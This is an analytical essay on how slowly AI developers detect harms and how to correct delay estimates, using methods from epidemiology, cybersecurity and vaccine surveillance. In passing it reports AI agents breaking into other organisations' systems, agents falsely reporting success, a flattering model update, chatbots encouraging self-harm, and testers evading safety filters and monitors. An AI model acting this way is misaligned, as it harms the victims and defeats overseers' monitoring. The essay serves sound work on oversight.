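The AI Incident Database recorded about 50 per cent more incidents each year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth, and by October 2025 that year's total had passed 2024's. Some of the rise must reflect more harm, because many more people now use AI. But Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of it. He also said that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those stories.

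Changes in press coverage and submission rates can double the number of recorded incidents even if the amount of harm stays the same. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen every month, journalists cover 5 per cent of them, and people submit 60 per cent of the covered events to the database. The database gains 30 incidents a month. If journalists then cover 8 per cent and people submit 75 per cent of those, it gains 60.

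The monthly count also depends on editors' time. If 60 incidents arrived in a month and editors could process only 40, the count would stop at 40 and the other 20 would wait. Hiring another editor would then make the count jump. Threat reports can have a similar effect, because a developer that reports 40 operations on one day may give editors a month's work at once.

The bias can also hide a real increase in a type of harm, because journalists may lose interest once it is no longer new. Atherton worries that present harms could become "part of the background noise".

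Sorting incidents by type helps only partly. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, while the share caused by AI systems that were not capable or robust enough has fallen since 2021. The number of such failures could still have grown if reports of deepfakes grew faster. The classifications also need more checking, because the researchers had not fully validated their method when Booth wrote about it. One of the researchers, Simon Mylius, is working with the database on ways to interpret the reports using ideas from disease surveillance.

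The press also often can't identify the system involved. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. A scam victim may know which social network carried the fake video but not which tool made it. In some of those cases, the developer could have the missing information in its records.

### Using private records in public databases

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would collect incident data and share it with databases like his. Eight years after he began, he says this has not happened as he hoped. Companies do keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and descriptions of model flaws. These can contain much of the same information without labeling the company as the cause of harm.

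He recommends that a company's lawyers work with its engineers to turn incidents into new safety requirements without increasing its legal risk. This could make products safer, and it is more realistic than expecting companies to volunteer evidence against themselves. But if it succeeds, the company may learn from an incident without outsiders learning anything from it. Protecting a company's records from lawsuits can also make it harder for an injured person to prove what happened.

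McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents. Organisations already share information about software flaws, and this meets less political opposition than collecting evidence of harm to consumers. He thinks one way forward could be H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 that would define types of AI incident and lay the groundwork for federal reporting. Starting with security would suit cases such as the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, but it would leave out people who became delusional or suicidal while using a chatbot. Families and journalists have had to do much of the work of finding those cases.

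In cybersecurity, the CVE system gives each publicly known software flaw a standard number so that organisations can be sure they are discussing the same one. A company can reserve a number before it publishes the details. An AI developer could likewise register a case upon confirming it, giving only the month and type of harm, and add a description after the investigation. Database editors could then match later news stories to the right case, and anyone could see how long the description took to appear. However, a company could make its record look better by leaving out its worst cases, unless an auditor could compare the register with the company's own files.

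## Estimating the delay from incomplete records

Averaging the delays of known cases usually underestimates how long AI harms stay hidden, because a harm that began recently can be among the known cases only if somebody found it quickly. One of Anthropic's agents broke into another organisation's systems in January 2026, and the company took between 182 and 242 days to notice. If an agent had done the same in June and Anthropic had again taken 242 days to notice, the case would not be discovered until early 2027, so an average taken at the end of 2026 would omit it.

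The data leave out events that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. Statisticians call this problem right truncation. Epidemiologists face it early in every outbreak, when many infected people have no symptoms yet. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of the time from infection to symptoms in early Covid-19 cases. Correcting for truncation raised the estimated average from 3.49 to 4.69 days, and the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99 per cent of cases from 10 to 14 days.

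### Why the average is too short

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose new harms grow at a steady rate r per day because more people are using a system, and the developer has the same chance, m, of finding each hidden harm on any given day. The delays then follow an exponential distribution with a true mean of 1/m days.

Long delays are rare in this model, where the share of harms with a delay of about d days is proportional to e^(−md). They are even rarer among the harms found so far. A harm found after a delay of d days must have begun at least d days ago, when fewer people used the system, and only a fraction e^(−rd) of all harms to date began that early. The share of found harms with a delay of about d days is therefore proportional to e^(−md) × e^(−rd), or e^(−(m + r)d). This is an exponential distribution with rate m + r, so the delays seen so far average 1/(m +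 r) days.

If the true mean is 180 days and deployment doubles every 120 days, then m is 1/180, or about 0.00556, and r is (ln 2)/120, or about 0.00578. The known cases would average 1/(0.00556 + 0.00578), or about 88 days, which is less than half the true mean. As long as the growth continues, a thousand known cases would give the same 88 days as a hundred, but the estimate would look more reliable than it is.

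An error of this size is realistic when growth is fast and delays are long. Charniga and colleagues report simulations in which ignoring right truncation made the estimated mean delay up to 50 per cent too short. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) explains that growth makes the problem worse because most cases are then recent, and recent cases are the most likely to be missing.

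The bias can also occur without growth. If use is steady but the system launched only 360 days ago, the same true mean of 180 days would produce known delays averaging about 86 days, because nobody could yet have seen a delay longer than 360 days.

The model also gives the share of harms found so far, which is m/(m + r), or 49 per cent in the example. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) derives an equivalent formula and tests the general approach on simulated outbreaks resembling the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In the simulations, by the time 4,500 people had been reported as infected, about 1,900 more had been infected but not yet reported. The reported share was close to 70 per cent in nearly every simulation, so dividing the reported cases by 0.70 gave a good estimate of the outbreak's size. But this correction works only if the analyst already has good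 estimates of the delay and the growth rate, and public AI cases provide neither.

### Errors in the other direction

Some mistakes make the delay look longer than it is. If use of a system is falling, a disproportionate share of the harms found this month will be old. A developer that searched a retired model's transcripts would find only old harms, and their average delay would be a poor estimate of the delay for models people use now.

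Uncertain start dates can have the same effect. *BETS* (2020), an analysis of early Covid-19 data, found that ignoring the epidemic's growth led to overestimates of the time from infection to symptoms. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it knew only the year a harm began and assumed a start date in the middle, about 183 days before the year's end. If use doubled every 120 days, most harms that year would have begun late, on average about 123 days before the end, so the assumption would add about 60 days to the estimated delay.

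The estimated delay also depends on what is counted. Paeth and colleagues describe the tension between treating a long-running harm as one incident and treating each victim's experience separately. Suppose a chatbot harms one person a day for 100 days before the developer finds out. The developer could record one incident with a delay of about 100 days, or 100 harms with an average delay of about 50 days. Both methods are defensible, but a developer that switched from the first to the second would appear to have halved its delay.

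### Estimating the harms not yet found

To correct for right truncation, the analyst groups harms by the month they began, not the month they were found. The analyst then counts how many harms in each group were found in the month they began, one month later, and so on. The table uses invented figures for a developer looking back at the end of June.

| Month harm began | Found that month | 1 month later | 2 months later | 3 months later | Found so far | Estimated total |
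|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 21 | 11 | 9 | 50 | 50 |
| February | 13 | 23 | 11 | 13 | 60 | 60 |
| March | 14 | 28 | 14 | 14 | 70 | 70 |
| April | 15 | 34 | 15 | – | 64 | 80 |
| May | 17 | 37 | – | – | 54 | 90 |
| June | 22 | – | – | – | 22 | 110 |

If no harm takes more than three months to find, the rows for January to March are complete. They contain 180 harms. The developer had found 36 of them (20 per cent) by the end of the month they began, 108 (60 per cent) a month later and 144 (80 per cent) two months later.

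Dividing each recent month's count by the share of events the developer would normally have found by that age gives an estimated total for the month. The estimates are 64 ÷ 0.8 = 80 for April, 54 ÷ 0.6 = 90 for May and 22 ÷ 0.2 = 110 for June. Estimating how many events have already happened from incomplete reports is called nowcasting. Between March and June, the raw counts fall by more than two-thirds, but the estimated totals rise by more than half.

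The same table can also be used to correct the delay. The average delay is 1.1 months across the 320 known harms, but 1.4 months in the three complete rows. Charniga and colleagues warn that correcting for growth as well would make the estimated delay too long.

The estimate for June is the least certain, because each of the 22 known harms adds five to the total. If the developer had happened to find 17 or 27 instead, the estimate would have been 85 or 135. Waiting another month would make the estimate much more certain, but a safety team may not want to wait when the number of harms seems to be rising.

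The three-month limit is also an assumption. If some harms take a year to find, even the January row is incomplete and all the totals are too low. An analyst can fit a curve to the delays and extend it beyond the last column, and Charniga and colleagues recommend comparing several curves. But curves that fit the first three months equally well can give very different estimates for the next nine, and the analyst can't tell which is right from three months of data.

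At the confirmation stage, right truncation can also distort a developer's estimate of what share of its flags are real. If investigators dismiss a false alarm in a day but need a month to confirm a real case, counting only closed cases will underrepresent the real ones. Britton and Scalia Tomba describe a similar error in estimates of how deadly Ebola was. Deaths came after 9 days on average and recoveries after 17, so counting only patients with a known outcome made the disease look slightly deadlier than it was.

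### When the delay pattern changes

Nowcasting assumes that a harm beginning in June will take about as long to find as one that began in January. This is no longer true if monitoring improves. Suppose the developer in the table installed a new monitor in June that found 40 per cent of harms in their first month instead of 20 per cent. If 55 harms began in June, the developer would find 22 of them that month. Dividing 22 by the old share of 20 per cent would give an estimate of 110, up from 90 in May, when the number of harms had actually fallen to 55.

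Publicity can cause the same error. If news coverage in June encouraged users to come forward, the developer might already have found 80 per cent of the harms that began in May, or 72 of the 90. Dividing by the usual 60 per cent would give an estimate of 120. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* lists changes in the reporting rate among the major biases in outbreak data. It adds that measures against a disease can change both how fast it spreads and what share of cases people report.

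An analyst who knows when a monitor changed can estimate the shares separately for the periods before and after the change. But the new shares take months to establish, so the developer knows least about its delay when it wants to know whether the change has helped.

The assumption is especially poor for harm by developers' own agents. Anthropic's search of old test transcripts in July 2026 found three break-ins within a day. If the search had begun a month later, all three delays would have been a month longer. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through a similar search. These delays depend mostly on how old the transcripts were when the companies decided to search them, so they are a poor guide to how long the companies will take to notice the next case.

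### Harms that nobody finds

Nowcasting can estimate only the harms that somebody will eventually find. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Somebody must be able to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the harm must fit the database's definition. If half of the harms that reached each stage got through it, fewer than 2 in 100 would reach the database, however long researchers waited.

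Two separate lists of harms can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose a developer's monitors find 40 harms of a certain kind in a year, users report 30, and 12 harms are on both lists. The users reported 12 of the 40 harms that the monitors found, or 30 per cent. If they also reported 30 per cent of all the harms, the total must be 100. In general, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / b

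where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and b is the number of harms on both. The two lists contain 58 different harms in all, so the estimate implies that 42 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals and then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a harm neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If users' complaints often prompt the developer to check its records, the overlap might be 20, and the formula would give a total of 60 even if the true number was still 100. The formula can also overestimate the total if the monitors mainly detect fraud while users mainly report distress. An overlap of only 5 would give an estimate of 240.

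Harms that could not appear on either list are harder to allow for. If another 100 harms left no sign that a monitor or a user would notice, the lists would be unchanged and the formula would still give 100 when the true number was 200. For AI, this problem probably makes most estimates too low, because harms that are dramatic and obviously involve AI are easier for everyone to spot. A result from two lists is therefore better treated as a minimum than as a best estimate.

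When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor had 9,218, along with 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident. They think the two databases' sources overlap substantially. A story that reaches one is therefore more likely to reach the other, which would make an estimate based on the pair too low.

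Matching the entries would also be difficult. The OECD's software groups articles about an event in four-day windows, so coverage that appears a week later may become a separate entry. If an analyst missed 2 of the 12 matches in the earlier example, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120. A developer could get a better estimate by comparing its own flags with reports from users who had not seen those flags, provided both lists covered the same kind of harm and the same months.

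### Harm compared with use

Even a perfect count of harms would not show whether a system was becoming more dangerous, because use may have grown faster than harm. In the framework by Mengesha and colleagues, the analyst first defines precisely who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately in two successive periods.

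In the framework, a harm is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is steady or growing. It is "mitigating" if harm per use is falling while use grows, even though total harm may still rise. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but at greater risk, and "receding" if harm per use is falling while use is steady or shrinking. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the harm is "unclassifiable".

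Their main case study concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It counts a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| Estimate for the US | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
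| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | About 0.56 times as high |

Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the harm as mitigating. Counting database entries alone would give a much more alarming impression. Matching entries in the OECD's collection rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

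The case study shows well why exposure matters, but its numbers are weak evidence that chatbots became safer. The researchers took OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to every month of both years and to every company's chatbot. They based the harmful share on OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations, which implied that 60 per cent of answers were unsatisfactory until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that. The fall from 60 to 33 per cent is essentially those test results averaged over the year. If real conversations went worse than the tests, or other companies' chatbots did not improve at the same time, the harm could have grown as fast as use.

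The researchers quantify some of this uncertainty by running many simulations in which each harm estimate can be wrong by up to a factor of two and each exposure estimate by up to a factor of 1.5. The weights are 58.6 per cent for mitigating, 31.6 per cent for unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent for escalating. These are not simple probabilities, because the method moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is uncertain. Without that adjustment, the weight for mitigating is about 82 per cent.

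Self-driving cars are a firmer example because US regulators require crash reports. Crashes involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and the weight for mitigating was 91 per cent.

Deliberate misuse is much harder to classify. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because attackers do not announce their attempts and most failed attacks go unreported. An AI developer is better placed than outsiders because it at least knows how many conversations and agent runs there were on its own service.

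Delays can also distort this framework's results. When its software compares periods automatically, it leaves out the latest three months to give reports time to arrive. This is sensible, but three months may be too short. Suppose harms began at a constant rate, took 180 days on average to surface and all surfaced eventually. Three months after the end of a year, the database would contain about 74 per cent of that year's harms and 97 per cent of the previous year's. Harm would appear to have fallen by about 23 per cent even though the rate had not changed. An analyst could correct this by dividing each year's count by the share of that year's harms that had surfaced, as in the nowcasting table.

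### How long intruders stay hidden in computer networks

Computer security already has a regularly published measure of detection delay. Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, defines dwell time as the time an attacker spends on a system before being detected. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for its 2025 investigations, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 16 days in 2022 and 10 in 2023.

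The overall median combines kinds of attack with very different detection times. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers under false pretences. Attacks involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access, went undetected for 393 days on average.

Ransomware lowers the overall figure because attackers have to reveal themselves to demand money. In 44 per cent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, that share was 14 per cent. Another 52 per cent of organisations found the first evidence themselves, and 34 per cent heard from another outside party.

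The median can also change when the mix of attacks changes, even if organisations detect each kind as quickly as before. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the attacking groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 per cent a year earlier, and this could raise the median because spies stay hidden longer. Mandiant attributes the increase in the median largely to long-running espionage and the North Korean workers. An AI developer that reported a single figure for fraud, self-harm and its own agents' break-ins would have the same problem.

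Mandiant's figures cover only targeted attacks that it investigated during the year, so they leave out intrusions that nobody detected and those that organisations handled without its help. They also group attacks by when Mandiant investigated them, not by when they began, so a rapid rise in new attacks would tend to make the median too short.

With those limits, 122 days is a more useful comparison than 14 for most AI misuse, because spies and fraudsters who use a chatbot also want to stay unnoticed. It is close to the median of about 125 days in the earlier illustration, where the mean was 180, but only because of the numbers chosen for that illustration. Neither figure is a suitable target for a developer's own tests, because the developer has a transcript of what the agent did, far more than a company usually has on an intruder, and should be able to detect harm much sooner.

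Dwell time ends when somebody detects the intrusion, while an AI developer's detection delay ends when a signal reaches the developer. At Hugging Face, dwell time, measured from the first theft of data, was at most about two and a half days. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the intrusion, did not stop its tests until eight days after it began.

Security firms also struggle to establish when an intrusion began. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so they can't see how an attacker got in a year ago. The problem would be worse for the AI models whose conversations Anthropic keeps for 30 days by default. If an investigator dated the start of a case from the oldest surviving conversation, the measured delay could not exceed 30 days, even if the misuse had gone on for a year.

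### The dates developers would have to publish

Outsiders cannot currently make these corrections for AI because threat reports such as Anthropic's leave out most of the dates. The table lists the minimum data each calculation would need.

| Calculation | Needed for each case | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay, corrected for right truncation | Onset and first signal | The date on which the data end |
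| Confirmation, notification and publication delays | First signal, confirmation, notification and publication | The number and age of cases still open |
| Nowcast | Onset and first signal, for many cases over many months | The dates on which monitors changed or large searches took place |
| Two-source estimate | Every source that found the case, and a way to match entries | The kinds of harm and the period each source covers |
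| Harm compared with use | Onset and type of harm | Conversations, users or agent hours in each month |

The developer should also publish the date of containment, because it shows how long the harm continued after the developer first had a chance to stop it. If the onset is uncertain, the developer should publish the earliest and latest possible dates rather than a single guess. Each record should also give the type of harm and whether the first signal came from a monitor, a user or an outsider, since the average delay across all cases could change just because the mix of cases changed.

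The number of open cases matters because investigators may close the easy ones first. Suppose a company has confirmed 90 cases in 10 days each and has another 10 that have been open for 200 days. The closed cases average 10 days. Including the open cases at their current age raises the average to 29 days, which is still too low because those investigations have not finished.

Developers have good reasons not to publish every detail of a case, but these calculations require few of them. Charniga and colleagues note that some researchers protect patients by giving dates relative to an undisclosed starting day, and suggest that wider date ranges could serve the same purpose. For AI cases, giving only the month would usually be precise enough when delays last several months, but not for a break-in that lasts three hours.

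A developer could also publish only totals, arranged like the nowcasting table, with one row for each month in which harms began. Very small totals could still identify a case, so the developer might have to combine some months or types of harm.

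## Measurements that could shorten the delay

A developer that kept all those dates could work out how slow it had been. To get faster, it also has to know which stage lets the most harm through, and that changes as more people use the system.

### The first catch

Suppose a monitor examines 90 per cent of a system's activity and flags half of the harmful events it examines, and staff read 2 per cent of its flags. The chance that they catch any one harmful event is p = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.009. If every event has this chance, independently of the others, the average number of events up to and including the first catch is 1/p, or about 111. But there is a 37 per cent chance that staff catch none of the first 111, and it takes about 330 events to make a catch 95 per cent likely.

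How long the 111 events take depends on how busy the system is, but their number doesn't. Suppose also that staff need 14 days after reading the flag to confirm the case, and that the harm continues until then.

| | 10 harmful events a day | 100 harmful events a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first catch | 11 days | 1 day |
| Events up to the first catch | 111 | 111 |
| Events during the 14 days of confirmation | 140 | 1,400 |
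| Total time | 25 days | 15 days |
| Total events | 251 | 1,511 |

Growth shortens the total delay by ten days, but six times as many harmful events get through, so a developer that published only its delay would seem to have improved.

Growth also increases the benefit of faster confirmation, but not of reading more flags. If staff read twice as many flags, the first catch comes after about 56 events instead of 111, which prevents about 56 events at either scale. Halving the confirmation delay prevents 70 events at the smaller scale and 700 at the larger one. A fast-growing developer should therefore worry more about slow confirmation than a small one.

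In these numbers, a flag counts as the first signal only once somebody reads it. If the first signal were instead the monitor's first correct flag, which comes after about two events on average, nearly all of the detection delay would count as confirmation delay.

The model fails when some events have no chance of detection. If half of the events are invisible to the monitor and the other half have twice the usual chance of detection, p still averages 0.009 and the first catch still comes after about 111 events. But the developer never catches the invisible half, and its early success with the rest may hide the problem. In some of the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected, users complain about agents that failed at a task and confidently reported success. A monitor that looks for dangerous requests isn't designed to flag those sessions, so the developer needs a source of information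 besides its own logs.

The model also fails for repeat offenders. If one person causes all 10 events a day and the monitor doesn't recognise how he words his requests, it misses every event for the same reason, and it is little more likely to catch one in a thousand events than in a single event. But a single catch may lead investigators to everything else he did. The 14 days matter most in cases like this, where the events have a common cause that the developer can remove. If each event comes from a different person acting alone, confirming one case doesn't help stop the others.

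### Random samples

Reading the most suspicious flags is a good way to find cases of a harm, but a developer needs a random sample of all activity to learn how common that harm is.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, takes such a sample every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking a particular rule. The system is more likely to pick items that have many views or that a separate model scores as risky, and an AI model then labels the sample. To correct for the uneven selection, an item that was ten times as likely to be picked gets one-tenth of the weight. This keeps the estimate unbiased, even though the sample contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as one based on views alone.

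Labelling with AI cut the cost more than tenfold and the time about 15-fold. With between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5 to 6.5 per cent in a rate. Dobi and colleagues treat their formula for the detectable change as a best case, because changes in topics and inconsistent labels often move the daily figure more than chance does. They also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting complaints is not a good substitute for measuring it.

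An AI developer could use the same approach after an update. Assuming perfect labels, which nobody has, it would need a simple random sample of about 430,000 users before the update and as many after it to detect a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent in the share of users in crisis. At 100,000 users a day, the second sample would take four to five days.

If the labelling model has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of harmless cases, the developer can correct its estimate with

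true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

With r at 90 per cent and f at 0.1 per cent, a measured share of 0.19 per cent implies a true share of about 0.10 per cent. If f is instead 0.12 per cent, the true share is only about 0.08 per cent. The developer therefore has to measure f very precisely, and measure it again whenever the labelling model changes.

Sampling can shorten the detection delay for a harm that changes a rate, as the flattering update to GPT-4o probably did. It is nearly useless for a single event, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI sampled real conversations for its October 2025 estimates of users in distress, but it published one figure for each sign of distress rather than a regular series. The clinicians who rated its models' answers agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so small changes in answer quality would also be hard to establish.

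Pinterest uses its labels only to measure prevalence, not to take action against anyone. An AI developer could reduce the intrusion on users by adopting the same rule, but it would first have to decide what staff should do if the sample included someone planning an attack.

### Planted test cases

Testers could open ordinary accounts, act out a known kind of misuse, and record when the monitor flags it, when somebody reads the flag and when staff reach a decision. The developer would then know exactly when the misuse began, which it often can't tell with real harm. This measures the detection and confirmation delays together. It also avoids the bias in delays calculated from known cases, which leave out the cases nobody has found, because the testers know which of their own cases were missed.

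The results can show which stage to fix. In the model above, if testers planted 100 cases, the monitor would examine 90 and flag 45, and staff would read about one. A monitor that flagged every case it examined would only double the number staff read, whereas having staff read every flagged case would multiply it by fifty.

The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a test in which developers planted false information in an automated software pipeline. The pipeline caught every obvious fake from the start. At first it caught only a third of the items that were outdated or came from a weak source, and two-thirds of those that combined real data with a wrong conclusion. By the 163rd round it caught them all. If the developers had planted only obvious fakes, the pipeline would have scored perfectly from the start. The final result may also overstate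 how well the pipeline detects false information, since the developers had many rounds to adapt the checks to these kinds of cases.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests a way to limit this problem when people test a model's safeguards. The developer pays testers large sums if they evade both its filters and the monitors that would get them banned. It trains the safeguards on the testers' requests only to repair specific weaknesses. Even good testers won't think of everything, a limitation Pramod and colleagues also acknowledge in their benchmark.

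A planted case can be hard to time. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the typical harm window was ten messages long for attacks split into small requests, but only two for instructions hidden in an email or web page. A test that recorded only the day of the flag would not show whether the flag came in time. One problem can also set off alarms elsewhere, as *From Load Tests to Live Streams* (2026) found in tests that planted artificial surges of traffic at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service. Testers need to decide beforehand which flags count if a planted account leads to flags on accounts linked to it.

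OpenAI has reported doing part of this by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously taken unwanted actions, with a new monitor running. The monitor caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. This tested the monitor but not how quickly staff would have read and judged its flags. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave one team the job of managing safety drills, which could measure staff response times if they included the people who handle flags.

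Planted cases take up reviewers' time and could do harm, for example if a fictional threat of violence sent real police to someone's door. At least one person who can stop a referral therefore has to know which cases are tests. The reviewers should not be told, because they may handle those cases with unusual care.

### Sequential tests

A developer that estimates a rate every week has to decide when a rise is large enough to act on. If it runs a separate test each week and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over a year in which the true rate stays the same. Testing once at the end of the year avoids this, but a harm that began in January would then go unnoticed until December.

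Researchers who monitor new vaccines have the same problem and use sequential tests, which let them check accumulating data repeatedly while keeping the total chance of a false alarm low. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the original test in 1945. It compares how likely the data would be if the risk had risen by an amount chosen in advance with how likely they would be if it had not risen. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), choosing the wrong amount can delay or hide a signal. A later version, MaxSPRT, therefore uses whichever increase fits the data best.

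For simple counts, let E be the number of cases expected so far at the normal rate and c the number found. When c is greater than E, the MaxSPRT score is

c × ln(c/E) − (c − E)

and otherwise it is zero. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, the analyst calculates a threshold before monitoring begins, based on the acceptable chance of a false alarm, the number of looks and the amount of data expected at each. The first score above the threshold is a signal. In this invented example, a developer normally finds 10 cases a week in its sample and has a threshold of 4.

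| Week | Expected so far | Found so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 44 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 4.3 |

The signal comes in week 4. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would have given one in week 2, so in this case protecting against false alarms delays the signal by two weeks.

Analysts can also choose when to accept more of that risk. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes dividing the total allowance among the looks according to how much of the expected data has arrived. With an allowance of 5 per cent, analysts might use 1.25 percentage points by the time they have a quarter of the data. Using less early helps prevent false alarms based on a handful of cases, but makes a real early signal harder to detect.

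Sequential testing, which repeats a test as data accumulate, has an encouraging record in vaccine safety. In 2005, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of health organisations, used it to show that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox raised the risk of seizures in young children. The chickenpox vaccine then became a separate injection. In the same year, reports of a nerve disorder increased after the launch of a meningitis vaccine, but the network's tests found no link and vaccination continued. Sequential testing can also help an AI developer decide that a rise in complaints is a false alarm.

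Trials on already known harms gave similar results. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that MaxSPRT found the known risks of four out of five drugs in the records of about eight million people, and gave no signal for two drugs included as harmless controls. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, a related test on a register of medical treatment found every hospital or doctor with truly unusual results, and one false positive. Hospitals would have learned of the problems significantly earlier from this test than they did from the state's public reports.

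These tests need stable data, which AI developers may not have. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that when the Datalink's developers tried their method on old records, a whooping cough vaccine known to cause more seizures than its replacement appeared to cause fewer. This was probably because the health organisations had become better at recording seizures over the years. A new monitor could mislead an AI developer in the same way. Most of these methods also assume that earlier data stay the same, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, but a developer's past counts change whenever reviewers reclassify an old flag.

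Waiting for complete records would reduce the second problem but add to the delay. Some studies using the Datalink waited 12 weeks for late records before testing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers estimated the missing data instead. Early signals can also fade. Gandhi and colleagues, who all work for the vaccine maker Pfizer, cite a fivefold increase in a nerve disorder that appeared early in the rollout of a shingles vaccine but did not persist.

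A mathematical guarantee against false alarms holds only if its assumptions do. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that sequential detectors run on real streams of forecasts raised an alarm in all 135 runs. The paper recommends counting how often the working system raises an alarm on data known to be clean. An AI developer could use data from a period in which extensive review had found no change.

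Like random sampling, sequential tests shorten the detection delay for harms that change a rate. They suit vaccine monitoring because each injection has a known date and most of the harms being monitored appear within a known period afterward. A model update also has a clear date, so sequential tests might work well for detecting a sudden increase in flattery. They would be much worse at detecting delusions that develop over months of daily use.

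Newer tests remain valid whenever the analyst chooses to stop, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes them as promising for monitoring AI in use. According to the paper, nobody had applied them to judging whether a developer or regulator has enough evidence. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement describes no such test. Pinterest uses a simpler, related method. Its system pages a member of staff when a weekly rate moves by more than a set amount, and experts then check the items that most influenced the estimate.

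### Searching old records again

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI searched old transcripts and found break-ins they had missed. Regular searches would shorten the delay in detecting harms that the live monitor missed, provided the detector had changed since the last search, because running the same detector over the same records mostly produces the same results.

Suppose a developer searches its records every 30 days with an improved detector that has a 30 per cent chance per search of catching each harm that earlier detectors missed. A missed harm waits an average of 15 days for the first search and takes an average of 3.3 searches to find, so the remaining delay averages about 85 days. If the developer keeps transcripts for only 30 days, each harm gets one search, and the transcripts for 70 per cent of the harms are deleted before they can be searched again.

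A cheap filter can keep costs manageable by selecting a small part of the records for a better model to read, as in Anthropic's largest search. Pinterest limits the cost by keeping its daily samples and periodically relabelling them with new versions of its labelling system, so that a change in the rules doesn't look like a change in users' behaviour. An AI developer could keep a small sample to relabel and delete the rest sooner. It could then correct its past estimates of a rate, but would lose most individual cases.

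Because a thorough search turns up older harms, anyone comparing companies' published delays should ask how much of their old records they have searched.

### The age of unresolved flags

The age of open flags can reveal a growing backlog that would not show up in an average over closed cases. Each day, a developer could record the number of open flags, their median age and the age of the oldest, with separate figures for the most serious categories. This is probably the easiest of the measurements to make, because the developer already has the timestamps.

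Outsiders could estimate the average wait from even less information. The developer would only need to publish how many flags arrive each day and how many are open, without describing any cases. If the queue is neither growing nor shrinking, dividing the number of open flags by the number that arrive each day gives the average wait in days. For example, if 1,000 flags arrive each day and 6,000 are open, the average wait is six days.

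These figures shorten the confirmation delay only if managers act on them, for example by moving reviewers to a queue where serious flags have waited too long. OpenAI's 30-minute goals apply the same idea to alerts about its own agents by limiting how long a flag can stay unresolved before staff pause the activity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists detection and triage, investigation, and external reporting as separate parts of its incident response, and these would be natural points to record the time.

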